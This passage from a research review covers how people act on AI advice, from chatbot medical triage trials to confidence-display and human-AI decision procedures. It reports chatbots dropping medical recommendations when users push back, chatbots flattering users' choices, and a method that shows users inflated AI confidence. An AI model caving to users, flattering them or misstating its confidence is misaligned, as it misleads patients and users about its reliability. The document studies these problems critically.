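The sepsis systems get patient information from hospital records. A chatbot often has only the information the user types, so the user shapes the advice as well as deciding what to do with it. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults, and 34% reported using chatbots for health. A quarter of all respondents used them to find the cause of symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

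A model of how people use a chatbot therefore needs an extra part. Suppose a person in situation $s$ sends message $m$, receives answer $z$ and takes action $a$. Then

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_{m,z} P(m \mid s)\,P(z \mid m)\,P(a \mid s,m,z).$$

The first factor describes what people with this problem tell the chatbot, the second how the chatbot answers, and the third how people respond to the answer. An exam question tests only the second factor, and only when the message contains all the information needed to answer.

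### Ten medical scenarios

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written descriptions of health problems and asked them to respond as though they had the problem at home. The ten scenarios included gallstones, pneumonia, a common cold and a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. For each scenario, participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they based that choice on. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

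Bean and colleagues randomly assigned three groups to use a large language model, the type of text-generating program behind modern chatbots. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action, given the full scenario |
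|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |
| Average | 94.9% | 68.6% | 56.3% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming at least one relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). For example, if 33% of chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 46% of the control group would have done so. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right action, and all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

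Participants using the models were less accurate than the models alone, by 60 percentage points in naming conditions and by about 12 in choosing a course of action. The course of action matters more to a patient's health, and the models alone got it right only 56.3% of the time, so even perfect communication would have left many people with the wrong advice.

The scoring may also exaggerate the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, even alongside wrong ones. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances to be right. This matters less for the comparison between chatbot users and the control group, because people in both groups answered the same question.

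### Where the information was lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 69% of conversations, compared with 95% of the time when they were given the full scenario. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included a relevant condition, so participants kept one from at most about half of the conversations in which a model mentioned one.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant given the gallstones scenario never described the location, severity or frequency of the pain. The scenarios included irrelevant details because real patients also have to work out what to mention. Some participants asked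 narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model could usefully answer.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. In two others, a model focused on an incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model gave part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the participants lived in the UK.

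In the most serious example, two people described the haemorrhage scenario to GPT-4o, and both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly sent one to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency because the messages were so similar, but only the first person had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important sign of bleeding around the brain that a doctor would have asked about. Even without that detail, the advice to lie down was wrong, because the three shared symptoms can also indicate meningitis.

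Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. When explaining their choices, two people seemed to treat the model as human, and one of them remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld information and later used it to check the model's suggestions, which is a sensible test but gave the model less information. Some participants caught mistakes. In a scenario about kidney-stone pain, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms and the participant steered it back to a correct conclusion.

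Thirty transcripts are enough to show that these failures happen, but too few to estimate how common each one is.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with MedQA, a collection of questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model and scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, so it doesn't test how well users decide what to tell the chatbot or judge its reply.

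Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with simulated users. They instructed GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge and had it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, well above the human results. Their choices also varied too little, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

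Simulated patients were also a poor guide to which scenarios real people found difficult. For the choice of action, their accuracy was only weakly related to human accuracy. Among GPT-4o users, human accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for every 10-point rise in simulated accuracy. For naming conditions, simulated and human accuracy were unrelated. These estimates are imprecise because each model had only ten scenarios, but they don't support replacing people with simulated patients.

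A likely explanation is that simulated patients pick out and describe symptoms in much the same way every time. GPT-4o also has medical knowledge that may influence which symptoms it reports, even when it is instructed to play a patient who has none.

### Tests of newer systems

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models they tested are now old. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit.

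Newer systems can still give poor advice about urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers collected 960 responses to 60 cases written by clinicians, under varying conditions. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke but underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. For example, it advised seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, instead of going to the emergency department. Because the test used written cases, it doesn't show what real users would have told the tool or done with its answers.

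A trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, is closer to the 2024 experiment. The trial, which the registry lists as completed, compares people who use a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with people who use a search engine. It also records participants' first guesses without help, which Bean and colleagues did not do, so the researchers can see how often the advice changes a decision and whether the change is an improvement.

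### Following advice on personal problems

People who understand advice may still not act on it. According to the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, studies of symptom checking with chatbots mostly record what people intend to do, and people say they would follow a chatbot's advice less readily than a doctor's.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report an experiment run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, with a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5%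 of the control group.

People reported following advice about health most often (73.0%) and advice about careers least often (64.8%). The researchers also had GPT-4o, the same model that gave the advice, rate how consequential, reversible and time-consuming the recommended actions were, and these ratings did not predict whether people followed the advice. Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed it. Giving GPT-4o personal information about the user raised the overall figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. (Experiments with advice fitted to the user have their own section below.)

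Following the advice had no clear benefit. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no difference. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. People who follow advice may be more motivated to change things in their lives.

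The experiment also provides little evidence about dangerous advice. A filter replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one.

### Advice about a donation

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 in real money and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without discussing it. After exclusions, the experiment had 572 participants, including the human advisors.

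| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Human advisor | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| Trustworthiness rating (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Conversations in which the advisor suggested an amount | 63.9% | 33.3% | – |
| Average amount suggested | £36.7 | £35.9 | – |
| Advisors who affirmed the person's choice | 87% | 47% | – |

The donations did not differ significantly, although people rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisors. But the experiment does not establish that advice has no effect, because the confidence intervals are compatible with ChatGPT lowering the average donation by about £10 or raising it by about £1, compared with no advice. The researchers' analysis found only weak evidence that the chatbot made no difference. They also did not instruct ChatGPT to persuade anyone, so the result does not show what a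 chatbot designed to raise donations could achieve.

In the medical experiment too, participants' opinion of the advisor was a poor guide to its usefulness. Bean and colleagues found that participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, even though they were worse at naming the relevant conditions.

### Why one experiment found high uptake and the other found no change

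The two experiments measured different things. Suppose someone plans to give £20, ChatGPT replies that £20 is a generous choice, and the person gives £20. If asked later, they could truthfully say they followed the advice. A comparison with people who had no advice would show no effect, because this person would have given £20 anyway. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet pointed out that counting followed recommendations to estimate adherence has the same problem.

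Luettgau and colleagues' control group had a conversation about hobbies instead, so the comparison cannot show how many people with a health or career problem would have taken the same steps without advice. Participants may also misremember what they did or give the answer they think the researchers want. And a person who tried only one of several suggestions from a 20-minute conversation could still say that they had followed the advice.

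The donation experiment has the opposite weakness. The advice was so close to what people would have done without it that following it could hardly have changed the average donation. When ChatGPT suggested an amount, it averaged only about £6 more than people gave without advice. ChatGPT also adapted its advice to each person. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly how to split the money, it allocated the full £97 to charity all 20 times.

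The type of decision probably matters as well. Someone with a puzzling symptom lacks information that a chatbot might have, while someone dividing a prize mainly has to decide how generous to be. The amount participants intended to give before the conversation accounted for about two thirds of the variation in what they gave. The conversations with ChatGPT lasted only about four minutes, which left little time to change anyone's mind.

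Differences in stakes are a less convincing explanation. Luettgau and colleagues found no relationship between stakes and uptake, but they did not vary the stakes experimentally, and few of their participants received very high-stakes advice. The quality of the justification may matter more. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that was badly justified.

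An experiment could settle whether chatbot advice changes what people do by recording what people with a real problem plan to do, giving advice to a random half of them, and observing what everyone then does. Asking people whether they followed the advice would be useful only in addition to this.

### Asking for missing facts

The transcripts suggest that a medical chatbot should ask questions before it answers, as doctors do when they take a patient's history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The paper argues that standard tests skip history-taking by giving the model a case that somebody has already put together.

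*SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five chatbots. Chatbots that interviewed users about their symptoms before offering a diagnosis were substantially more accurate than one that let users guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The researchers judged accuracy against participants' own reports of their illness, an imperfect standard. They also scored the chatbots' diagnoses rather than the users' decisions, so the experiment supports using interviews to get missing information from users, but it doesn't show whether interviews keep users from misunderstanding the advice.

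### Making the answer clear and checking that the user understood it

A chatbot's answer can be hard to use because it includes too much. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots' advice on how urgently to seek care, gives the example of a dizzy user who receives self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions in one long reply. The user needs to answer the questions first, but they come at the end.

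Participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment might have done better if the chatbot had given one clear next step and then asked them to say in their own words what they would do and why. If someone advised to call an ambulance had answered "rest at home", the chatbot could have corrected the misunderstanding in time. The experiment did not include such a check, so its benefit is a reasonable guess.

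A check of this kind could backfire if the chatbot changes its advice when the user disagrees. Mediafax's *AI îi face pe plac pacientului*, a Romanian news report, describes a British study of 700 simulated conversations about sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Five free chatbots recommended a medical assessment in all 350 conversations in which the simulated patient agreed to one. When the patient played down the same symptoms and refused tests, the chatbots kept the recommendation in only 225 of 350 (64%). In a scenario where the patient had already fallen asleep at the wheel, they kept it in 32%. Real patients may resist in other ways, but the medical facts were identical in both sets, so the change in advice had no medical basis.

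### Testing with real users

Bean and colleagues recommend testing systems first with written scenarios, which put nobody at risk, and moving to more realistic conditions only after a system succeeds on them. Their participants were not ill, frightened or in pain, and might have described real symptoms better or worse than invented ones.

One study of a later stage tested AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, researchers at Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center analysed its conversations with 98 patients in 2025. AMIE asked about symptoms and medical history, suggested possible diagnoses and wrote a summary for the doctor, while clinicians watched and could intervene. The clinicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, though they clarified medical points in five cases, and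 the researchers found one invented statement. All the patients had already booked an urgent appointment with a doctor, so the study could not test whether AMIE helps people decide to seek care, the decision that most of Bean and colleagues' participants got wrong.

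## Experiments with advice fitted to the user's likely response

Researchers can record how people respond to advice, fit a model to those responses, and use the model to change the advice. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) did this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* by altering how confident an AI appears to be. This approach began with their experiment, and later researchers have built simulated users from its data.

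### Learning a response model from people's answers

Participants did one or more of four tasks, each with 32 two-choice questions. They judged which of two periods a painting came from, which of two US cities a photograph showed, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or which of two income levels a person in census data belonged to. They answered by placing a marker on a scale between the two choices, with the midpoint meaning complete uncertainty. They then saw the AI's answer as a second marker and could move their own. Between 49 and 79 people in the United States did each task, which gave 7,871 pairs of answers.

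The "AI" was really the average answer of an earlier group of people. This made the advice more confident on easy questions than on hard ones, and its confidence was roughly calibrated. The advice was right on 78% to 90% of questions, depending on the task. Nobody learned during the experiment whether an answer was correct.

People moved their marker noticeably in only about half of the cases. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore split the response into two steps and trained a small neural network for each:

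1. An activation network estimates the probability that a person will change their answer at all. Its 12 inputs include the person's initial confidence, the AI's confidence, whether the two agree, and the person's age, education and opinion of AI.
2. An integration network takes the same inputs and estimates how far the person will move the marker. It learns only from cases in which somebody moved it.

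On people left out of training, the activation network had an AUC above 0.81, where guessing would give 0.5. The integration network explained 73% of the variation in how far people moved (R² = 0.73). That figure covers only cases in which people moved, so it does not measure how well the two networks together predict a person's final answer.

The activation network predicted the most changes when the advice was confident and wrong. Most people started with the right answer, and confident advice that contradicted it made many of them less sure.

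### Altering the confidence on display

Let $p$ be the AI's true confidence in one of the two answers, and let $A = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the same confidence expressed as log-odds, which are zero when the AI is undecided. Vodrahalli and colleagues displayed

$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A|+\beta)}}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the display shows the true confidence. Increasing $\alpha$ makes the displayed confidence rise faster with the true confidence, and increasing $\beta$ raises the minimum displayed confidence. The sign term keeps the recommended answer the same.

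An AI that is 62% confident has log-odds of ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the adjusted log-odds are 0.49 + 1 = 1.49, so the user sees 82%. Even an AI barely above 50% would appear at least 73% confident.

To choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the researchers kept the two networks fixed and searched for the values that minimised the expected error of people's final answers. For one question, that is

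$$(1-p_{\text{act}})\,L(r_1,y) + p_{\text{act}}\,L(\hat r_2,y),$$

where $p_{\text{act}}$ is the predicted probability of a change, $r_1$ is the person's first answer, $\hat r_2$ is the predicted new answer and $y$ is the truth. $L$ is a logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily and stands in for accuracy. The search arrived at a large $\beta$, so the display jumped from one side of the scale to the other with little in between. Everyone saw the same transformation, so the system needed no personal information once it was in use.

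Exaggerating an AI's confidence can help people who overrate their own judgement. Suppose a user adopts the AI's answer only if its displayed confidence is at least 10 percentage points higher than their own. The user is 60% confident, the AI favours the other answer with 68% confidence, and the AI is right in two thirds of such disagreements. If the display shows 68%, the user keeps their own answer and is right a third of the time, but if it shows 71%, they switch and are right two thirds of the time.

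The drawback is that the displayed confidence no longer matches the AI's actual confidence. If the AI is 62% confident in each of 100 answers but the display shows 82%, a user who trusts the display expects 18 mistakes and gets 38.

### What happened when people saw the altered confidence

The researchers recruited 50 new people in the United States for each task and randomly showed each person either the true or the altered confidence. On nearly all of the four tasks, the altered version produced larger gains in accuracy and in confidence in the correct answer. The gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was right about 90% and 87% of the time, than for sarcasm and income, where it was right 78% of the time.

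The researchers then used the same transformation with 50 people in the United Kingdom for each of two tasks. With altered confidence, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher on the paintings task and 1.7 points higher on the cities task. In the combined US and UK data, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

A smaller experiment raises doubts about how much the response model contributed. The researchers randomly assigned 100 people doing the painting task to different displays, one of which made the AI look nearly certain of every answer. After adjustment for differences in people's first answers, advice raised accuracy by 19.0 points with the true confidence, 28.5 with the fitted transformation and 29.1 with constant near-certainty. People changed their answers somewhat more often with the fitted transformation, but it raised accuracy no more than constant near-certainty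 did.

This is unsurprising because the advice was right 90% of the time, while people in the original data were right 64% of the time without it. Almost any method of getting people to follow such advice would help. Even with the fitted display, participants' final accuracy in the smaller experiment was 82.7%, lower than if they had always followed the advice. A harder test would use a task in which people rely on the AI too much, so that a developer using a good response model would need to lower the displayed confidence.

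Vodrahalli and colleagues admit that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user", and they describe their methods as unsuitable for practical use at present. Their stated aim was to show that developers should take users' behaviour into account. (Whether shaping advice in this way is manipulation belongs to the dispute described in a later section.)

### Deciding whether to ask a person at all

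*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from how the system presents its advice to the whole decision procedure. People are impressionable here if their answers depend on how the system presents its output. For each case, the system chooses whether to consult a person or use its own answer, what to show the person, and how to combine the person's answer with its own. Each consultation has a cost $c$, and the aim is to keep the sum of errors and costs low.

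A hospital's costs change, for example when specialists are busy. Gao and colleagues therefore train a model once to predict the outcome of every available combination of choices. When the cost or the measure of error changes, the system recalculates which combination is best without retraining. They prove that if the model's predicted losses are within $\varepsilon$ of the real ones for all the relevant policies, the resulting policy is at most

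$$2\varepsilon + \frac{\log|\mathcal{A}|}{\tau}$$

worse than the best policy in a chosen comparison set. Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of combinations, and $\tau$ is how strongly the system favours the one with the lowest predicted loss. The guarantee for learning such a model requires past data in which every combination had some minimum chance of use in every kind of case. This is the overlap condition from the theory of consequence models, applied to displays instead of treatments.

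For the main test, Gao and colleagues refitted the two-step response model from the 2022 data and used it as a simulated user in place of new participants. On the sarcasm task, with no penalty for consulting the user, simulated accuracy was 72.2% when the user always saw the AI's true confidence and 73.3% when the user always saw an altered one. The full system reached 80.6% but consulted the user in only 9.9% of cases. The AI alone scored 77.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from bypassing the user, and a system that decides nine cases out of ten itself is no longer an advisory system.

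A second test used recorded assessments by 159 radiologists of 324 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, the system chose between the AI's assessment, the radiologist's own and the radiologist's with AI help. Scores measured how close each stated probability came to the truth, with 1 as the maximum. When consultations carried no penalty, choosing case by case scored 0.795 for one type of abnormality, compared with 0.771 for the best single rule, and 0.768 for another, compared with 0.743. This is better evidence than the test with the simulated user because the responses came from real people. But the researchers had only 65 X-rays left for testing, and no radiologist in the study worked with the system making these choices.

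In a third test, on house prices, the average error fell from 13.4% to 10.5%, although the system asked its simulated users to revise their estimates in only 2.8% of cases. Most of its improvement over the best single rule came from choosing between a person's first estimate and two AI estimates.

### Inferring what the user has forgotten

The response models above use things a developer can observe, such as a person's initial confidence. People also act on beliefs the developer cannot see, some of them false. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) gives the example of someone looking for a lost phone in places that seem absurd to an onlooker. The search makes sense if the person misremembers where they last used the phone.

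The program uses a user's actions to estimate how limited their memory is. For each possible limit, it simulates how the user's memories might have decayed, works out what the user would then believe, and calculates how likely a sensible person with those beliefs would be to take the observed action. It gives more weight to the limits that make the observed actions likely.

Suppose a user sees an object at the start of a maze and later has to turn left or right depending on what it was. A user with a good memory turns the right way 95% of the time, and a forgetful user 50% of the time. If both kinds are equally common, a user who makes one wrong turn is ten times as likely to be forgetful as to have a good memory, because forgetful users make that mistake 50% of the time and the others 5%. An assistant that knew how much a user forgets could give direct instructions to someone who forgets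 nearly everything and a brief reminder to someone who has lost a single detail.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, on a maze of this kind, where it recovered the memory limit from fewer than 100 steps. The simulated users forgot things exactly as the program assumed, and the program was given the rules of the maze. A real person may turn the wrong way because they were distracted or wanted to see what was there, and the program would count that as forgetting.

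### Staying silent to keep the user's attention

The user's attention is another hidden quantity, and advice can use it up. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, describe a driver who parks in their own garage every day while the car warns of collisions. The driver learns to ignore the warnings and may then ignore one that matters. In the model by Chen and colleagues described earlier, the developer sets a penalty for each piece of advice, whereas here the penalty comes from the advice's effect on the user's later attention.

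The user in this model follows advice with probability $\theta$, which can change after each decision. If the user would have been right anyway, the advice was redundant and $\theta$ falls to $(1-\eta)\theta$. If the advice prevented a mistake, or the user ignored it and made one, $\theta$ rises to $\theta + \eta(1-\theta)$. When the system gives no advice, $\theta$ also rises after a mistake and otherwise stays the same. The system cannot observe $\theta$ and has to estimate it from the user's successes and mistakes.

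With $\eta = 0.3$, five redundant warnings in a row reduce $\theta$ from 1 to $0.7^5$, or about 0.17. Suppose the driver then reaches an unfamiliar car park, where they would judge the space correctly 30% of the time without help. With a correct warning, they succeed with probability 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.3, or about 42%. If the system had stayed silent in the garage, the driver would have followed the warning and been certain to succeed.

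In simulations that alternated unpredictably between familiar and unfamiliar situations, users made 86.6% correct decisions with well-timed advice, 83.6% with constant advice and 65.1% with none. These users never made a mistake in familiar situations, so withholding advice there did no harm. When Steyvers and Mayer lowered users' accuracy in familiar situations to 80%, the best policy was to advise every time.

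The simulations also assume that advice is never wrong and that users can tell whether they would have succeeded without it. Steyvers and Mayer did not test these rules on people. The rule that attention rises after a user makes a mistake while the system is silent is especially doubtful, because a driver who hits a pillar without any warning from the system might switch it off.

### How people respond when an AI withholds advice

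An experiment with people supports part of this account. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. They answered, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. The AI gave a randomly chosen half of the participants no advice on two of the tasks between the third and the sixth, while the other half received advice on every task. In the last two tasks, both groups received advice under the same rules, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

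The researchers told participants in the first half that the AI would advise when its input seemed beneficial, but chose the silent tasks at random. All the advice was correct in both groups. Any difference in the last two tasks therefore reflects how people reacted to the silences, not better advice. After exclusions registered in advance, 455 people remained.

| Participants | Accepted advice after constant advice | Accepted advice after two silences |
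|---|---|---|
| 115 with the highest self-rated expertise | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| 340 others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant (p = 0.016), although the fall among the less confident participants was not significant on its own. Weighted by group size, the two changes almost exactly cancel out, so a developer who looked only at the average would conclude that withholding advice makes no difference to acceptance.

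Silences seem to have kept the self-described experts from accepting less advice over time. On questions they first got wrong, their acceptance fell from 57% to 41% during the experiment when they received constant advice, but rose from 61% to 67% when the system was sometimes silent. Their accuracy did not explain the effect, so a developer would have to ask users how expert they consider themselves rather than rely on test scores.

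Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to the effort of comparing each recommendation with one's own judgement. Self-described experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes gave no recommendation. But in the researchers' analysis, reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the difference of about 15 in acceptance, and participants reported their effort only after they had made all their decisions.

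Another limitation is that when one group got no advice, the other was advised to choose the second of two equally good options, which was useless to anyone who had already chosen the first. The researchers found no sign that these extra disagreements caused the decline. Participants also made only eight decisions in about 15 minutes, far fewer than a clinician makes with a hospital system in a month.

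### New users, new tasks and new advice

A developer who fits a response model to one group of people usually wants to use it for another. The transfer from the United States to the United Kingdom is encouraging because the altered confidence still improved accuracy. But the British participants answered the same questions and saw the same advice. The test also evaluated the altered confidence rather than the response model itself. Showing constant near-certainty had worked about as well, so a crude response model might also have passed.

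Comparing the predicted and actual responses is a more demanding test. The two networks predicted that altered confidence would raise the share of changed answers by 9.1 percentage points. The share actually rose by an average of 3.3 points across the four tasks in the United States and 14.3 points across the two in the United Kingdom. The predicted direction was correct, but the predicted rise was nearly three times the actual rise in the United States. Small samples probably explain some of the error.

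There is less evidence about new tasks, because Vodrahalli and colleagues tested the altered confidence on the same four tasks that supplied the training data. The only information the networks receive about a question is how confident the person and the AI are, so a developer could apply them to a medical diagnosis without technical difficulty. But their predictions may be wrong for doctors, and the researchers list the lack of expert users as a limitation.

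Changing the confidence that an AI displays can make the training data less representative. In that data, an AI that appeared 82% confident was usually answering a fairly easy question. Once a developer alters the display, 82% can also appear on a question that is hard for the AI, and users may react differently. When Gao and colleagues lowered the accuracy of the simulated advice to about 70% and then 60%, they retrained their model each time. The model can adapt without retraining to changes in costs and in the measure of error, but not to changes in how people respond.

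People's responses to advice may also change as they use the system. The 2022 networks treat each user as fixed, but the self-described experts in the finance experiment became less receptive within eight decisions, even without learning whether the advice was right. Users who did get feedback could discover that a displayed "82%" means 62% and begin to discount it. The present evidence supports using fitted response models to choose which displays to test, on people and tasks like those in the training data, but not to set the advice a doctor sees without measuring the doctor's responses again.

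### Independent judgements with a human tie-breaker

A developer can also have the AI give no advice, which removes the need to predict how people would respond to it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and breaks the tie.

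Let $p_H$ be the accuracy of each person and $p_{AI}$ that of the AI. If all errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})\,p_H + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H.$$

The three terms cover the cases in which the first person and the AI are both right, only the first person is right, and only the AI is right. In the last two cases, the second person has to choose correctly.

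For an advised user, let $h$ be the probability of accepting the AI's answer when it would correct a mistake, and $f$ the probability of accepting it when it would introduce one. If users never change an answer that the AI agrees with, their accuracy is

$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-f) + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,h.$$

Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80% of the time, and an advised user accepts half of the helpful corrections and 30% of the harmful ones. In 100 cases, the results are:

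| First person | AI | Cases | Correct with a tie-breaker | Correct with an advised user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 16.8 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 82.6 | 77.8 |

The whole difference comes from the 24 cases in which the AI could correct the first person. The tie-breaker sides with the AI in 70% of them, while the advised user accepts the correction in only half. An advised user who accepted 70% of the helpful corrections, and still only 30% of the harmful ones, would do as well as the tie-breaker.

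The procedure can be less accurate than the AI alone. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people were still right 70% of the time, overall accuracy with a tie-breaker would be 86.8%.

Berger and colleagues applied the tie-breaker procedure to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on subjects such as skin cancer, colonoscopy, faked videos and criminal rearrest. They combined the recorded answers of people who had worked without advice and compared the results with the answers of people who had received it. The procedure was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. When the AI also explained its answers, the procedure still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all involving fake hotel reviews, which unaided people spotted with 51% accuracy.

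In these data, advised users accepted 34% of the corrections that would have helped them and 20% of those that would have harmed them. So they were reluctant to change their minds and not very good at telling when they should.

The independence assumption did not hold, because tie-breakers were not equally accurate when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements when it was right, but against it in only 47% when it was wrong, because people and the AI tended to find the same cases hard. With these measured rates and the same number of disagreements, accuracy in the example is 79.6% for the tie-breaker and 75.4% for the advised user. The tie-breaker keeps most of its advantage, but the AI alone would be slightly more accurate, at 80%.

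When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than advised users. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If an AI's rare mistakes are much more dangerous than a person's, average accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between the two methods.

The main drawback is the need for a second person. In the example, 38 of every 100 cases need one, which produces 4.8 more correct decisions, or one for about every eight extra judgements. In the datasets, 22% to 49% of cases needed a tie-breaker. The comparison therefore somewhat favours the procedure, because it uses more human labour than a single advised user. Berger and colleagues suggest using the best people as tie-breakers, so that experts see only the disputed cases. People paired with a low-performing tie-breaker did slightly worse than they would have done with advice.

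Berger and colleagues recombined old answers, so their tie-breakers did not know that they were breaking ties. In live use, a senior doctor who receives only disputed cases would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and might judge the cases differently. The procedure also suits treatment decisions less well than diagnoses. Each of the ten datasets offers two possible answers, so three judgements always produce a majority. The physicians in the 2026 sepsis experiment had 14 to 16 plans to choose from, and two physicians and an AI could easily have picked three different ones. Many clinicians in the sepsis experiments also adopted part of the AI's recommendation, which a physician who never sees it cannot do.

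## Field studies in shops, warehouses and hospitals

Field studies record how people respond to advice at work, where they have stock to sell or patients to treat and have often seen many earlier recommendations from the same system. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, observe that algorithmic assistants have repeatedly failed to improve human decisions. Companies provide some of the most detailed evidence, because they record every order and can measure the result in money or time.

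### Good and bad overrides

Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) tested how letting merchants override a data-driven tool affected profitability at a retailer of car spare parts. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, the merchants overrode the tool 71.24% of the time, which lowered profitability by 5.77%. If the overridden decisions involved about as much money as the others, overrides lowered profitability on those decisions by about 8% on average, since the whole loss came from 71% of decisions.

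Overrides increased profits for products whose sales were still growing and reduced them for mature and declining products. A new part has little sales history for a tool to learn from, and a merchant may know things the history does not yet show, such as how popular a new car model is. The retailer might therefore do best to allow overrides only for growing products.

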